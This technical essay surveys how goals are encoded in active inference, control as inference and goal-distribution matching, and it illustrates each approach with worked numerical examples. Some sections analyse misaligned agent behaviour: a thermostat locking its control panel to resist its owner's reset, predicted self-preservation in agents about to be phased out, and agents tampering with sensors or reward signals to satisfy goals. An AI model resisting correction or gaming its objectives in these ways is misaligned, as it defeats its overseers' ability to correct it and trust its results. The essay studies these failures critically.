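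A reflex can tolerate a strong bias towards the expectation, because it only has to close the gap between 35 and 37 degrees. The bias is more harmful in an agent that compares plans. Without a coat, the creature would end up at 34°C in freezing weather, and its credence in freezing weather is 0.43. Suppose it multiplies the probabilities in this forecast by those in an optimistic expectation, 0.9 for 37°C and 0.1 for 34°C, and rescales the results. The probability of getting cold falls to 0.08. With the utilities from before, going without the coat now has an expected utility of 9.2 instead of 5.7, which is higher than the 7 for wearing it. The creature therefore leaves its coat behind because it expects to be warm, and a sharper goal would make it underestimate the risk even more.

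Learning what to want is also difficult. Junker and colleagues describe a challenge from the philosopher Colin Klein, which starts from Lewis's remark that "Any values can go with any credences". Someone who predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must keep the prediction after a long, thirsty walk, or it would stop motivating them to find water. But they should give it up on learning that the water is contaminated. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't distinguish the two cases without a long list of conditions for when the prediction may change, and an animal seems unlikely to be born with such a list. If desires are separate from beliefs, the person stops wanting that water.

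Some human disorders are also easier to explain if one mechanism represents what will happen and another represents what the person is driven to do. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* mentions people with addictions who feel a strong compulsion to take a drug that they expect to be unrewarding, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel urges to do things that they believe will have no effect.

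Lewis's theorem also rules out the optimistic version, in which the value of a thing is an unconditional credence about something with a fixed meaning, such as body temperature, and evidence updates that credence. The contradiction takes fewer steps to derive than in Lewis's own case. Suppose the agent desires A exactly as much as it expects A. Once it learns A, its credence in A is 1, so its desire for A is at the maximum. If learning A must not change how much the agent desires A, that desire was already at the maximum, so the agent could desire A only if it was already certain of A.

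The problem remains even without the premise that learning A leaves its value unchanged. A tautology has credence 1, so no news could be more welcome. But in Jeffrey's theory, the value of a tautology is an average of the values of A and not-A, so if one of them is worse news than the tautology, the other must be better.

Supporters can avoid the proof's conclusion by saying that the agent does not update its optimistic expectations by Bayes's rule. This protects the goals, but it leaves the agent with beliefs that evidence cannot correct. If the agent does update these expectations on evidence, its beliefs become accurate, but its goals shift towards whatever happens. Either way, the encoding fails the requirement that evidence should not change values and values should not distort beliefs.

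### Goals as a second distribution

The other theory that Junker and colleagues identify began in 2015, when Friston and colleagues introduced expected free energy. Its usual implementation has three separate tables. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, table B describes how actions change the state, and table C holds the preferred observations. The agent learns A and B from experience and uses C to score its plans.

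Junker and colleagues illustrate the separation with an agent that prefers to see red but lives in a world where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Someone who accepts Hume's distinction between belief and desire would say that the agent has both.

Supporters of active inference often deny this. The 2022 textbook describes the preferences as an implicit belief that the agent will get what it prefers. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution over states, however the agent uses it. A table that serves as the standard for choosing plans, and does not change when forecasts change, works as a desire whatever people call it. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) also holds that the theory is compatible with ordinary talk of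 beliefs and desires, even though its equations have no term called "desire".

Some supporters appeal to Friston's free energy principle, according to which anything that keeps itself in existence will appear to minimise free energy. On a radical reading, the principle leaves no room for desires. Junker and colleagues reply that if the principle only means we can describe such systems *as if* they minimised free energy, it doesn't specify the mechanism. That mechanism could include a separate store of preferences.

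Champion and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Many papers write P(o) for both the probability of an observation under the agent's model and its preferred probability, so the two look like one distribution. Champion and colleagues instead use two distributions, a forecast and a target, and write that the preferences "are not part of the generative model".

They also prove what can go wrong when the two run together. A 2019 derivation by Parr and Friston seems to need two assumptions. One is that hidden states produce observations in the same way under the forecast P and the target g. The other is that an observation x supports the same conclusion about the hidden state z under both. By Bayes's rule, these assumptions give

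P(x | z) × P(z) / P(x) = P(x | z) × g(z) / g(x)

Cancelling P(x | z) gives P(z) = g(z) · P(x)/g(x). For any one observation x, P(x)/g(x) is constant, so P(z) and g(z) are proportional. Both sum to 1, so they are equal, and the agent can prefer only what it already expects.

For example, suppose the creature expects mild weather with probability 0.8, but its goal distribution gives mild weather 0.99. After it feels a draught, its forecast gives freezing weather a probability of 0.43, while applying Bayes's rule to the goal distribution would give 0.03. The two could match only if the creature's goal was for one day in five to be freezing. Champion and colleagues note that more recent presentations of the theory, including the 2022 textbook, avoid this mistake.

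Lewis's theorem does not apply to a separate table C that evidence does not change, for the same reason it does not apply to any fixed goal distribution. But keeping C in a separate table does not by itself prevent evidence from changing it. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 model by Sajid and colleagues in which the agent learns C by Bayesian updating and so comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. In simulations where the agents met obstacles more often than the goal, they learned to prefer the obstacles.

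Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and therefore becomes a lifelong lover of spaghetti, whether or not it tasted good. They argue that to learn values properly, an agent needs a rule for updating C that differs from its rule for updating beliefs. Active inference does not yet have an agreed rule for updating C.

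### Four ways to write a goal on a small grid

A designer who puts the goal in its own table still has to choose the numbers. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested four choices. Their agents started in the top left corner of a grid of nine tiles and had to reach the bottom right corner. They could see which tile they were on, but had to learn what their actions did. Each agent played 200 episodes of five steps and compared 256 four-move plans, six of which led to the goal.

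The goals differed in two ways. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft goal spread it out, with more on tiles closer to the target. Some agents had intermediate goals, which marked out a route by using a different goal distribution for each step. The others had the same distribution at every step. There were ten agents for each of the four combinations.

| | With intermediate goals | Without intermediate goals |
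|---|---|---|
| Hard goal | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth on | On the goal tile 14.2% of the time |
| Soft goal | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout | On the goal tile 15% of the time |

The percentages on the right appear to be shares of all steps. If so, a perfect score would be 20%, because an agent can reach the goal only on the last of its five steps. In most episodes at least 60% of these agents succeeded, although their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 before recovering. With ten agents of each kind, the difference between 14.2% and 15% means little.

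The agents with intermediate goals performed best, but they kept to one of the six routes and learned the least about their environment. The agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, though the experiment did not test this.

Without intermediate goals, the agents failed because some plans that did not lead to the goal scored better than plans that did. The agents had rarely tried these misleading plans and did not know where they led, so their forecasts were spread out. Risk is the KL divergence between the forecast and the goal distribution, and a spread-out forecast can be closer to a sharp goal than a confident forecast of the wrong tile is.

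Suppose a goal assigns a probability of 0.92 to the target tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. Under a familiar plan that reaches the target on the fourth move, the agent is certain to be on a wrong tile after each of the first three. A plan so unfamiliar that the agent could be on any tile after every move gets a much lower total risk.

| Plan | Risk (KL divergence), four moves | Cross-entropy, four moves |
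|---|---|---|
| Familiar, reaches the target on the fourth move | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Unfamiliar, might be on any tile | 7.6 | 16.4 |

The agent that minimises risk chooses the plan it knows nothing about, whereas one that minimised cross-entropy would choose the familiar plan. Intermediate goals solve this problem because the familiar plan then matches the goal at every step, which lowers its risk to 0.3. In the experiment, soft goals also reduced this preference for the unknown plan.

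Two other parts of the algorithm limited the damage. The agents' probabilities for their plans combined expected free energy with variational free energy, which was high for unfamiliar plans. At each step, the agents also added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended each action and took the action with the highest total, rather than following the single most probable plan. The six good plans all used the same two actions, so those actions usually had the highest totals. Trying an unfamiliar plan also taught the agents where it led, which helps on a grid where mistakes do no harm. Where one mistake could be serious, the score is hazardous because it rates a plan as less risky when the agent doesn't know where it leads.

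### How close it comes to reinforcement learning

Many engineers would approach the grid with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Active inference is nearly equivalent to reinforcement learning, although its supporters often present it as an alternative that doesn't use rewards.

*Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) shows that expected free energy obeys almost the same equation as the value function in reinforcement learning, with the sign reversed. In both, the value of a situation is what the agent gets at the next step plus the value of the situation it then reaches. In active inference, the agent gets the logarithm of the observation's probability under the goal distribution, plus a bonus for information. Torresan and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that minimising expected free energy also maximises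 reward in problems with a fixed number of steps. The proof requires a goal distribution derived from the rewards by the exponential formula, and planning that accounts for what the agent will learn along the way.

The main remaining difference is the information bonus, which engineers can add directly to a reinforcement learning algorithm. They can also translate algorithms from either framework into the other, and the problems of specifying goals carry over. Shin and colleagues call the choice of a goal distribution "the same question" as the design of a reward. Torresan and colleagues likewise match a hard goal to a reward that the agent gets only at the end, a soft goal to a reward for partial progress, and intermediate goals to the old practice of rewarding each stage of a task.

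Shin and colleagues learn the goal from an expert's demonstrations instead of writing it by hand. Their method did about as well as established methods for inferring rewards from behaviour. It also has the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because it has to assume something about the expert's mistakes.

### Meeting a goal by altering the sensor

Levine's version of active inference defines the goal distribution g over observations, so the matching utility depends only on what the agent observes. The designer wants the creature to have a warm body, but if g is a distribution over thermometer readings, the creature can also satisfy g by holding the thermometer near a fire.

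The information term gives some protection, because a thermometer by the fire gives no information about the creature's body. Suppose the goal assigns probability 0.9 to a reading of 37°C and 0.1 to 34°C, and a thermometer measuring the body is perfectly accurate. A good coat keeps the creature at 37°C with probability 0.95, and a thin one with probability 0.6. Otherwise its temperature falls to 34°C.

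| Plan | Expected surprise | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear the good coat | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Wear the thin coat | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Hold the thermometer by the fire | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The creature prefers the good coat to the fire, but the fire to the thin coat, so its honesty depends on having an effective honest option. It also depends on the temperature of the goal distribution. A designer might halve the temperature to sharpen the goal and make the creature more reliable. This raises the probability of the preferred reading to about 0.99, but it also makes the creature more likely to cheat, because the fire now beats even the good coat by 0.01 to 0.03.

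Unreliable sensors make matters worse. In an example adapted from Champion and colleagues, a sensor shows "warm" 60% of the time when the creature is warm and 40% of the time when it is cold. If the goal is to see "warm" 80% of the time, no mixture of warm and cold states can produce it, and solving the equations gives the two states "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Champion and colleagues conclude that designers who want matching preferences over states can't choose preferences over observations freely. The creature can still act on the goal, but getting warm scores 0.78, while jamming the sensor so that it always shows "warm" scores 0.22, and lower scores are better. The ambiguity term does not discourage jamming, because a jammed sensor is perfectly unambiguous.

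The obvious remedy is to define the goal distribution over states instead of observations. The creature forecasts that heating the thermometer will leave its body at 34°C. If g assigns that body temperature a probability of 0.1, the surprise of the outcome is 2.30 nats. Champion and colleagues also consider preferences over states safer because, mathematically, such preferences always imply consistent preferences over observations.

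They point out, however, that designers can specify preferences over states only once the agent has a model with states in it. In systems that use neural networks, the agent learns its own hidden states, and each may mix several features of the world, so nobody can tell which one represents "warm body". Designers then specify preferences over observations instead. Torresan and colleagues report that larger active inference systems commonly treat the reward from a standard test environment as one of the agent's observations and make high values the preferred ones. In these systems, the agent could tamper with the reward signal itself.

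### Does minimising surprise make an agent accept correction?

Some researchers expect active inference to be safer than reinforcement learning. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) proposes a system of cooperating language models, each of which expresses active inference's usual tables as English sentences. Wen argues that the drive to minimise surprise makes such a system naturally averse to risk and promotes corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from people. The proposal includes no experiments, but the definition of expected free energy is enough to test the argument about corrigibility.

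A heating system might have a goal distribution that assigns probability 0.9 to observing 21°C and 0.1 to observing 18°C. Its owner is about to reset the goal to 18°C. If the system allows the reset, it will observe 18°C, which has a surprise of 2.30 nats under its current goal. If it locks the control panel, it will observe 21°C, which has a surprise of 0.11 nats. The system might learn something from the owner's wishes, but the answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most 0.69 nats of information, less than the 2.19-nat difference in surprise. It could also listen to the owner and still lock the panel. Minimising expected free energy therefore favours resisting the correction.

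A designer could have the system judge each future by whatever goal it will have at the time. This would remove its reason to protect its current goal but give it a reason to acquire goals that are easy to satisfy.

Minimising variational free energy makes the system better at predicting when its owner will intervene. This doesn't make it obedient, because the predictions are as useful for avoiding corrections as for accepting them.

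The claim about risk aversion is also weak. The agents on the grid, which minimised expected free energy, gave some plans low risk scores because they could not predict where those plans led.

Wen's predictions count against the claim about corrigibility. Wen expects agents of this kind to develop strategies for preserving themselves and acquiring resources, and recommends watching for survival strategies in obsolete agents about to be phased out. The proposed safeguard is that agents must state such aims openly, as extensions of the preferences people gave them. Wen also proposes tests for future systems, including how well they respond to human feedback during a task and how far they drift from their original constraints. These two tests can conflict, since a system that refuses to change its original preferences would pass the second and fail the first.

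The stronger part of the proposal is that it explicitly separates beliefs from preferences, in sentences that people can read and edit. This would help meet the requirement that people can read and correct the goal, provided the sentences control what the system does. Wen warns that language models may learn to produce safe-sounding statements unconnected to their behaviour.

A designer can still make a heating system corrigible by choosing a goal distribution that gives high probability to the system observing that it has carried out its owner's instructions. The corrigibility would then come from the goal distribution, and a reinforcement learning system with a matching reward would be corrigible too. As long as the goal is about observations, following a forged instruction would satisfy it just as well as following a real one.

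## Control as inference: planning by assuming success

Control as inference turns planning into a problem for Bayes's rule. The agent assumes that it will succeed, then works out which actions it probably took. Several researchers developed versions of this idea from the early 2000s, hoping to plan with the algorithms that statisticians use for inference. Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gave the standard account. (He is not the Levine who wrote *Math for AI Safety*.)

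### The optimality variable

A world-model contains nothing about which results are good. Sergey Levine therefore adds an invented yes-or-no event to every time step, the optimality variable O. Its probability depends on the reward r for taking action a in state s:

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Each extra unit of reward makes success (O = 1) 2.72 times as probable. The agent assumes that O = 1 at every step, although nobody observes O.

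Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the formula gives valid probabilities only if no reward is above zero. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) notes that values above 1 don't harm the inference, because only their relative sizes matter. If the rewards have an upper limit, a designer can also subtract that limit from every reward. This is as harmless as adding a constant to every utility in a goal distribution, but only if all plans have the same number of steps. Subtracting 3 from each reward takes 6 from the total for a two-step plan and 30 from the total for a ten-step plan, so an agent that can choose when to stop would gain a reason to stop early.

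### Conditioning on success

A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions. Its probability before the agent assumes success, P(τ), is the product of two kinds of factor: the probability of each action under some default policy, usually a uniform one, and the probability of each state given the previous state and action. The second kind makes up the dynamics, the part that the agent doesn't control. Bayes's rule multiplies P(τ) by the probability of success at every step. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so

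P(τ | success) ∝ P(τ) × exp(total reward of τ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If every action has only one possible result, the default policy is uniform and all plans have the same length, the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest reward. This is the exponential formula for a goal distribution again, applied to whole plans.

Planning by assuming success works differently when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, for an average of only 0.6. The default policy chooses each option with probability 0.5, and the designer has subtracted 3 from every reward so that no success probability exceeds 1.

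| What happens | Probability before | Probability of success | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure reward | 0.50 | 0.135 | 0.36 |
| Gamble pays | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.53 |
| Gamble doesn't pay | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.11 |

An agent that draws its action from the last column gambles 64% of the time. It earns 0.74 on average, less than the 0.80 it would earn by choosing between the two options with a coin toss.

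The last column also shows why. If the agent gambles, it treats a win as 83% likely (0.53 out of 0.64), when the true probability is 20%. This happens because Bayes's rule revises everything the agent is uncertain about, and success is evidence of good luck as well as good choices. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes this "optimistic inference" as a known problem for planning methods that condition on reaching a goal.

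### Averaging before taking the logarithm

An agent that minimises cross-entropy uses the same exponentials but doesn't become optimistic, because it takes logarithms before it averages. Conditioning on success averages the exponentials first. On a logarithmic scale, the score of an action is

ln Σ P(x | a) × exp(r(x))

where x ranges over the possible outcomes. With the original rewards, the gamble scores ln(0.2 × e³ + 0.8 × e⁰) = 1.57, and the sure reward scores 1. The best outcome dominates the sum even though it is unlikely.

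Sergey Levine explains the result by describing an agent that thinks it can influence chance but is penalized for departing from the true odds. The numbers fit this description exactly. Raising the probability of a payout from 0.2 to 0.83 would raise the gamble's average reward to 2.50. The penalty is the KL divergence between the new odds and the true ones, which is 0.93 nats, and subtracting it from the average reward gives 1.57.

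The same arithmetic makes the agent nearly ignore disasters. Suppose a shortcut leads to no loss 99% of the time and a loss of 100 otherwise, while a detour always leads to a loss of 0.5. The shortcut's expected loss is 1, so the detour is better. But the shortcut scores ln 0.99, or about −0.01, and the detour scores −0.5, so the agent takes the shortcut 62% of the time. Raising the loss from an accident from 100 to a million would not change the scores or the 62%, because e^−100 is already practically zero.

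Lowering the temperature makes the agent less reliable here, although it usually has the opposite effect. The table shows results for the original gamble. The last column is for an agent whose corrected rule keeps the true odds.

| Temperature | Gambles after conditioning | Probability it gives to a payout | Gambles with the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 51% | 53% | 45% |
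| 1 | 64% | 83% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 99% | 31% |

### Holding the dynamics fixed

The corrected rule lets the assumption of success change the agent's actions but not the dynamics. Sergey Levine derives it by looking for the policy whose trajectories, under the true odds, come as close as possible to the success-conditioned ones. That policy maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's choices of action. The agent can compute it by working backwards from the last step:

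Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a

This is the soft Bellman equation, where Q is the value of an action, V is the value of a state, and s′ is the next state. The ordinary Bellman equation sets V to the highest Q, which the logarithm approximates when the differences in value are large. The agent takes each action with probability exp(Q − V). Exact conditioning would replace E[V(s′)] in the first line with ln E[exp(V(s′))], which is the only source of the optimism about chance.

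In the example, the sure reward has a Q of 1 and the gamble has a Q of 0.6, so the agent gambles 40% of the time and earns 0.84 on average. It judges the odds correctly but still gambles because the objective rewards varied actions. Lowering the temperature now makes it gamble less often, and an agent that always took the action with the highest Q would never gamble.

The repair depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, and Levine puts the agent's own trajectories first. If the success-conditioned trajectories came first, the closest policy would gamble 64% of the time even with the true odds held fixed, because it would copy how often each action appears among the successes.

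Entropy also affects which states the agent seeks. A state with ten actions worth 0 has a V of ln 10, or about 2.30, while a state with a single action worth 2 has a V of 2. The agent therefore prefers the first state, only because it has more actions. Replacing the sum with an average over a default policy removes this effect in this example, since the first state then has a V of 0.

Levine calls the repair "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from plain probabilistic inference. The agent no longer just conditions on success, because the designer has to specify which parts of the model that assumption may change. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries describe a 2024 entropy correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues that turns the objective into expected reward. It rests on the same observation that an agent can't manipulate the noise in its environment.

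Rosas and colleagues treat both kinds of planning as special cases of a more general method. It averages values with the formula (1/β) ln E[exp(βV)], using one β for actions and another for chance. The soft Bellman equation sets the β for chance to zero, which gives the ordinary average. Exact conditioning at a temperature of 1 sets the β for chance to 1. The table shows the gamble's value under different settings, compared with 1 for the sure reward.

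| β for chance | How the agent treats chance | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Assumes the worst | 0 |
| −1 | Gives bad outcomes extra weight | 0.21 |
| 0 | Uses the true average | 0.60 |
| 1 | Conditions on success | 1.57 |
| +∞ | Assumes the best | 3 |

An agent's attitude to risk is therefore a separate setting, which the rewards don't determine. A designer who conditions on success makes the agent risk-seeking, perhaps without noticing.

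### Success as a conditional belief

Before the logarithm, an action's score is P(success | a), the agent's credence in success given the action. This is desire as conditional belief, so Lewis's theorem does not refute it. (That control as inference escapes the theorem is an inference from the two constructions, not a published result.)

The encoding escapes the theorem, but that only makes it consistent. By Jeffrey's formula, P(success | a) is the expected utility of a for someone whose utility is exp(r). That person would prefer the gamble to a sure reward of 1. If the designer meant r to be the utility, the encoding doesn't preserve the intended preferences.

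A designer can avoid this by making the probability of success proportional to utility. With r/3 in place of exp(r − 3), the sure reward scores 0.33 and the gamble 0.20, so both their order and their ratio are correct. In longer plans, however, the probabilities of separate successes multiply, whereas rewards usually add. The designer therefore has to define one success for the whole trajectory and loses the convenient step-by-step calculation.

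If the formula for success stays fixed, the greater danger is that the agent's values distort its beliefs. Suppose the agent has chosen the gamble, and someone offers insurance that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the gamble fails. The true probability of failure is 0.8, so the insurance is worth buying. An agent that used its success-conditioned distribution as a forecast would put that probability at 0.17 and refuse. The agent needs a forecast that doesn't assume success, because the assumption is not evidence that the gamble will succeed.

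### Goals by conditioning or by priors

Active inference also treats planning as inference, but it represents the goal as a prior over observations instead of adding an event to condition on. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) derives both methods in the same notation to isolate this difference. In this account, control as inference keeps the world-model accurate and adds the goal separately, while active inference biases the world-model itself towards what the agent prefers.

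Control as inference keeps its world-model accurate only if the designer holds the dynamics fixed. Millidge and colleagues assume this and note that policies otherwise tend to seek risk. Many active inference agents store their preferences in a separate table, so their forecasts need not be biased either.

Agents also explore differently under the two methods. A control-as-inference agent varies its actions at random, through the entropy term, while an active inference agent seeks informative observations, through expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues trace the difference to where each method puts the goal in its mathematics. When they moved an active inference agent's goal from the prior to the likelihood (the probability of an observation given a state), the information term disappeared and they recovered the control-as-inference objective for fully observed environments.

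Suppose an active inference agent faces the gamble with a goal distribution proportional to exp(r) and a model that represents the result as a hidden state. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.6, and seeing the result provides 0.50 nats of information, for a total score of 1.10. The sure reward scores 1, so the agent gambles about 53% of the time. It gambles because it values learning the result, even though it knows the chance of winning is only one in five, whereas the agent that conditions on success gambles because it expects to win.

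*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares how the two methods learn in an unfamiliar environment, with the dynamics held fixed for control as inference. At any fixed temperature, both keep trying every action with at least some minimum probability, so their losses grow in proportion to the number of episodes. For instance, the agent that gambles 40% of the time loses an average of 0.16 per round, or 160 over a thousand rounds, however much it learns.

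Always taking the action with the highest score does not solve this. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that such agents can permanently abandon the best action after a few unlucky trials. The information bonus shrinks roughly as one over the number of trials, while the error in an estimated value shrinks only as one over the square root of that number, so the bonus becomes too small to make the agents try the action again. If the bonus is instead the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, the agent's total loss grows only with the square root of time. With a fixed goal, this guarantee is still no better than that of an established method that doesn't use information gain.

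### Luck and ignorance

An agent can be uncertain because the world is random or because it hasn't yet learned how the world works. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that standard control as inference does not account for the second kind of uncertainty. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1, another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The agent considers the two possibilities for the second action equally likely. If it has more than six rounds to play, it should try that action once, because one try reveals which possibility is true.

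The standard method replaces the unknown reward with its average, which is zero. With ten actions, it tries the unknown action only 4% of the time at a temperature of 1 and less than 0.1% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, even though that action has a 50% chance of being the best. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the method's "posterior" over optimal actions generally has no close relationship to the agent's actual credences about which action is optimal.

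Their remedy, K-learning, also uses the average of exponentials, but applies it to the agent's uncertainty about its environment. At a temperature of 1, the unknown action scores ln(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁻²) = 1.33, more than the safe action's 1. The agent now tries the unknown action 13% of the time, and 89% of the time at a temperature of 0.2. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) describes this as deliberately seeking risk about unknown features of the environment.

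In a harder test, an agent had to move right at every step across a grid to reach the only reward, and it received a small penalty for each move right. K-learning performed well on large grids, but the standard method did not.

Optimism is useful here because trying the action removes the uncertainty and therefore the bonus. An agent can't learn from experience how the next spin of a fair wheel will land, so its optimism about luck is never corrected. But optimism about ignorance is safe only where mistakes do little harm. If the unknown action could yield a reward of −2,000 instead of −2, its score would fall only from 1.33 to 1.31.

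### Learning from lucky successes

Some AI systems condition on success without a formal world-model. One example is the Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021. Developers train it on records of past behaviour to predict the next action from the current situation and the total reward that followed. They then enter a high total reward and carry out the actions it predicts.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how planning by assuming success goes wrong. In their simplest environment, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. A third of the recorded plays that earned exactly 1 came from this gamble, so a model that imitates those plays gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the model is correctly learning how common each action is among plays that earned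 1, not which action pays the most on average.

They also proved that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably achieve a requested result only if knowing the result would not change the odds of what the environment does after each action. Their method, ESPER, groups trajectories by features that carry no information about luck and conditions the model on a group's average reward instead of a single trajectory's reward. The table gives the best scores in three games of chance, where the highest possible average is 1.

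| Game | Asking for a reward | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the same problem: in a random environment, asking for a high reward selects actions for their chance of a high reward rather than for their average reward.

Russo (2026) gives a more favourable result in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proving that imitating the actions from successful trajectories never lowers the probability of success, even in a random environment. But the improvement can be tiny. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

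The theorem is consistent with the first example, in which conditioning did worse than a coin toss. The agent's probability of success rose there, from 0.19 to 0.20, but its average reward fell because success, as the exponential defines it, is not what the designer wanted. Other definitions of success give very different results for the same gamble.

| Definition of success | Gambles after conditioning | Average reward |
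|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 50% | 0.80 |
| Probability exp(r − 3) | 64% | 0.74 |
| Probability r/3 | 38% | 0.85 |
| Reward of at least 1 | 17% | 0.93 |
| Reward of 3 | 100% | 0.60 |

Russo proves that a probability proportional to the reward never lowers the average. A threshold can do better, as a threshold of 1 does, but one that is too high selects volatile options. Likewise, in Russo's example with 100 options, moderately high thresholds helped pick out one reliably good option, while extreme ones favoured worse options that occasionally gave large rewards.

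Conditioning on success is now common in language model training. Developers sample many answers, keep those that pass a test and fine-tune the model on them. Russo points out that writing text involves no luck of the kind that misleads a gambler, because each word the model chooses is added to the text. Luck does play a role when a language model acts in the world. Developers who fine-tuned a trading agent only on its profitable days would make profitable days more likely, but they might also increase its average losses, because the filter discards ruinous days and slightly bad days alike.

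## Matching a goal distribution instead of maximising

An agent that looks for the highest-scoring outcome will also find any outcome that was mistakenly scored too high. In 2022 Beren Millidge proposed that the designer convert the scores into a goal distribution with the exponential formula. The agent then tries to make its distribution over future states match the goal distribution instead of seeking the highest score.

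Millidge gave two safety reasons for matching a goal distribution instead of maximising. If many outcomes are acceptable, a matching agent spreads its probability over all of them, so it seldom ends up at the optimum, where errors in a learned reward are most likely to do harm. And because the goal is a probability distribution, designers can use Bayes's rule to learn it from data and to represent their uncertainty about it.

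### Evidence and divergence objectives

The proposal builds on a distinction between two kinds of objective in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021). If p is the distribution of outcomes an agent expects and g is the goal distribution, an evidence objective minimises the cross-entropy H(p, g), and so maximises expected utility. A divergence objective minimises KL(p‖g), which adds the entropy bonus.

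In their simulation, the goal was a curve with two humps, a broad one centred on 1 and a narrower one centred on 4. The evidence objective produced a single sharp spike at the curve's highest point, while the divergence objective reproduced both humps almost exactly. The more sharply a goal peaks at one outcome, the less the two objectives differ.

People sometimes behave like the second kind of agent. When one option wins 90% of the time and another wins 10% of the time, many people choose the worse option about one time in ten. They then win 82% of the time, compared with 90% if they always chose the better option. Millidge and colleagues suggest that in changing environments, the extra exploration might make up for this loss. But a divergence objective produces this behaviour only if the goal distribution gives the two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the goal were to win with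 probability 0.99, the agent would always choose the better option.

Millidge and colleagues classify the control-as-inference objective as an evidence objective. Expected free energy is not exactly an evidence objective or a divergence objective, because it bounds each only under certain conditions. Kenny (2025) instead reformulates active inference as divergence minimisation in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*. The resulting criterion for choosing actions differs from expected free energy by an entropy term.

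### One target for perception and action

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to perception. The agent minimises KL(p(x, z)‖τ(x, z)), the divergence of the actual distribution p of its inputs x and internal variables z from a target τ. Past inputs are fixed, so the agent can only adjust its beliefs about them, and for these inputs the target serves as a world-model. The agent can still influence future inputs, and for those the target serves as a set of preferences. Millidge and colleagues show that this joint divergence is never smaller than the divergence objective, so an agent that makes it small also brings the distribution of its inputs close to the one it prefers.

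Designers can add a reward by multiplying the target by exp(r(x)). Without a reward, the agent settles into what Hafner and colleagues call a niche, where it encounters inputs in proportion to how well its model can learn to predict them. They see this as a way to make task rewards optional. But it is a drawback for a designer with a particular goal, because the agent's preferences then depend on what its model can predict.

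The framework can also describe many kinds of system. An ordinary reward maximiser fits it if the target includes the agent's own distribution over inputs, which cancels the entropy bonus. Hafner and colleagues note that any system whose behaviour has stabilised fits trivially, with that behaviour as the target. We therefore learn little about an agent's safety from knowing that it minimises a divergence unless we also know the target.

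### Preferring a coin toss to either result

Suppose a delivery drone can leave a parcel at the front door or the back door, and its goal distribution gives each a probability of 1/2. Always using the same door has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the goal, while choosing by a fair coin toss has a divergence of zero. A drone that minimises divergence therefore strictly prefers the toss to either door, whereas a maximiser that values both doors equally would be indifferent between all three options. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that expected reward does not distinguish between an agent that always takes one of several equally good trajectories and one that varies them.

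The drone's preference violates the independence axiom. It prefers the toss to the front door, so the axiom requires it to prefer a half chance of the toss to a half chance of the front door when both lotteries otherwise lead to the back door. But the first lottery leads to the back door three times in four and has a divergence of 0.13. The second is a fair toss between the doors, with a divergence of zero, so the drone prefers the second. No utility function over the two doors can represent these preferences.

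This can stop the drone from acting at all. If the coin lands on "front door" and the drone reconsiders, going to the front door now has a divergence of 0.69 and another toss has zero, so it tosses again. A designer can prevent this by making the drone stick to the plan it chose before the toss.

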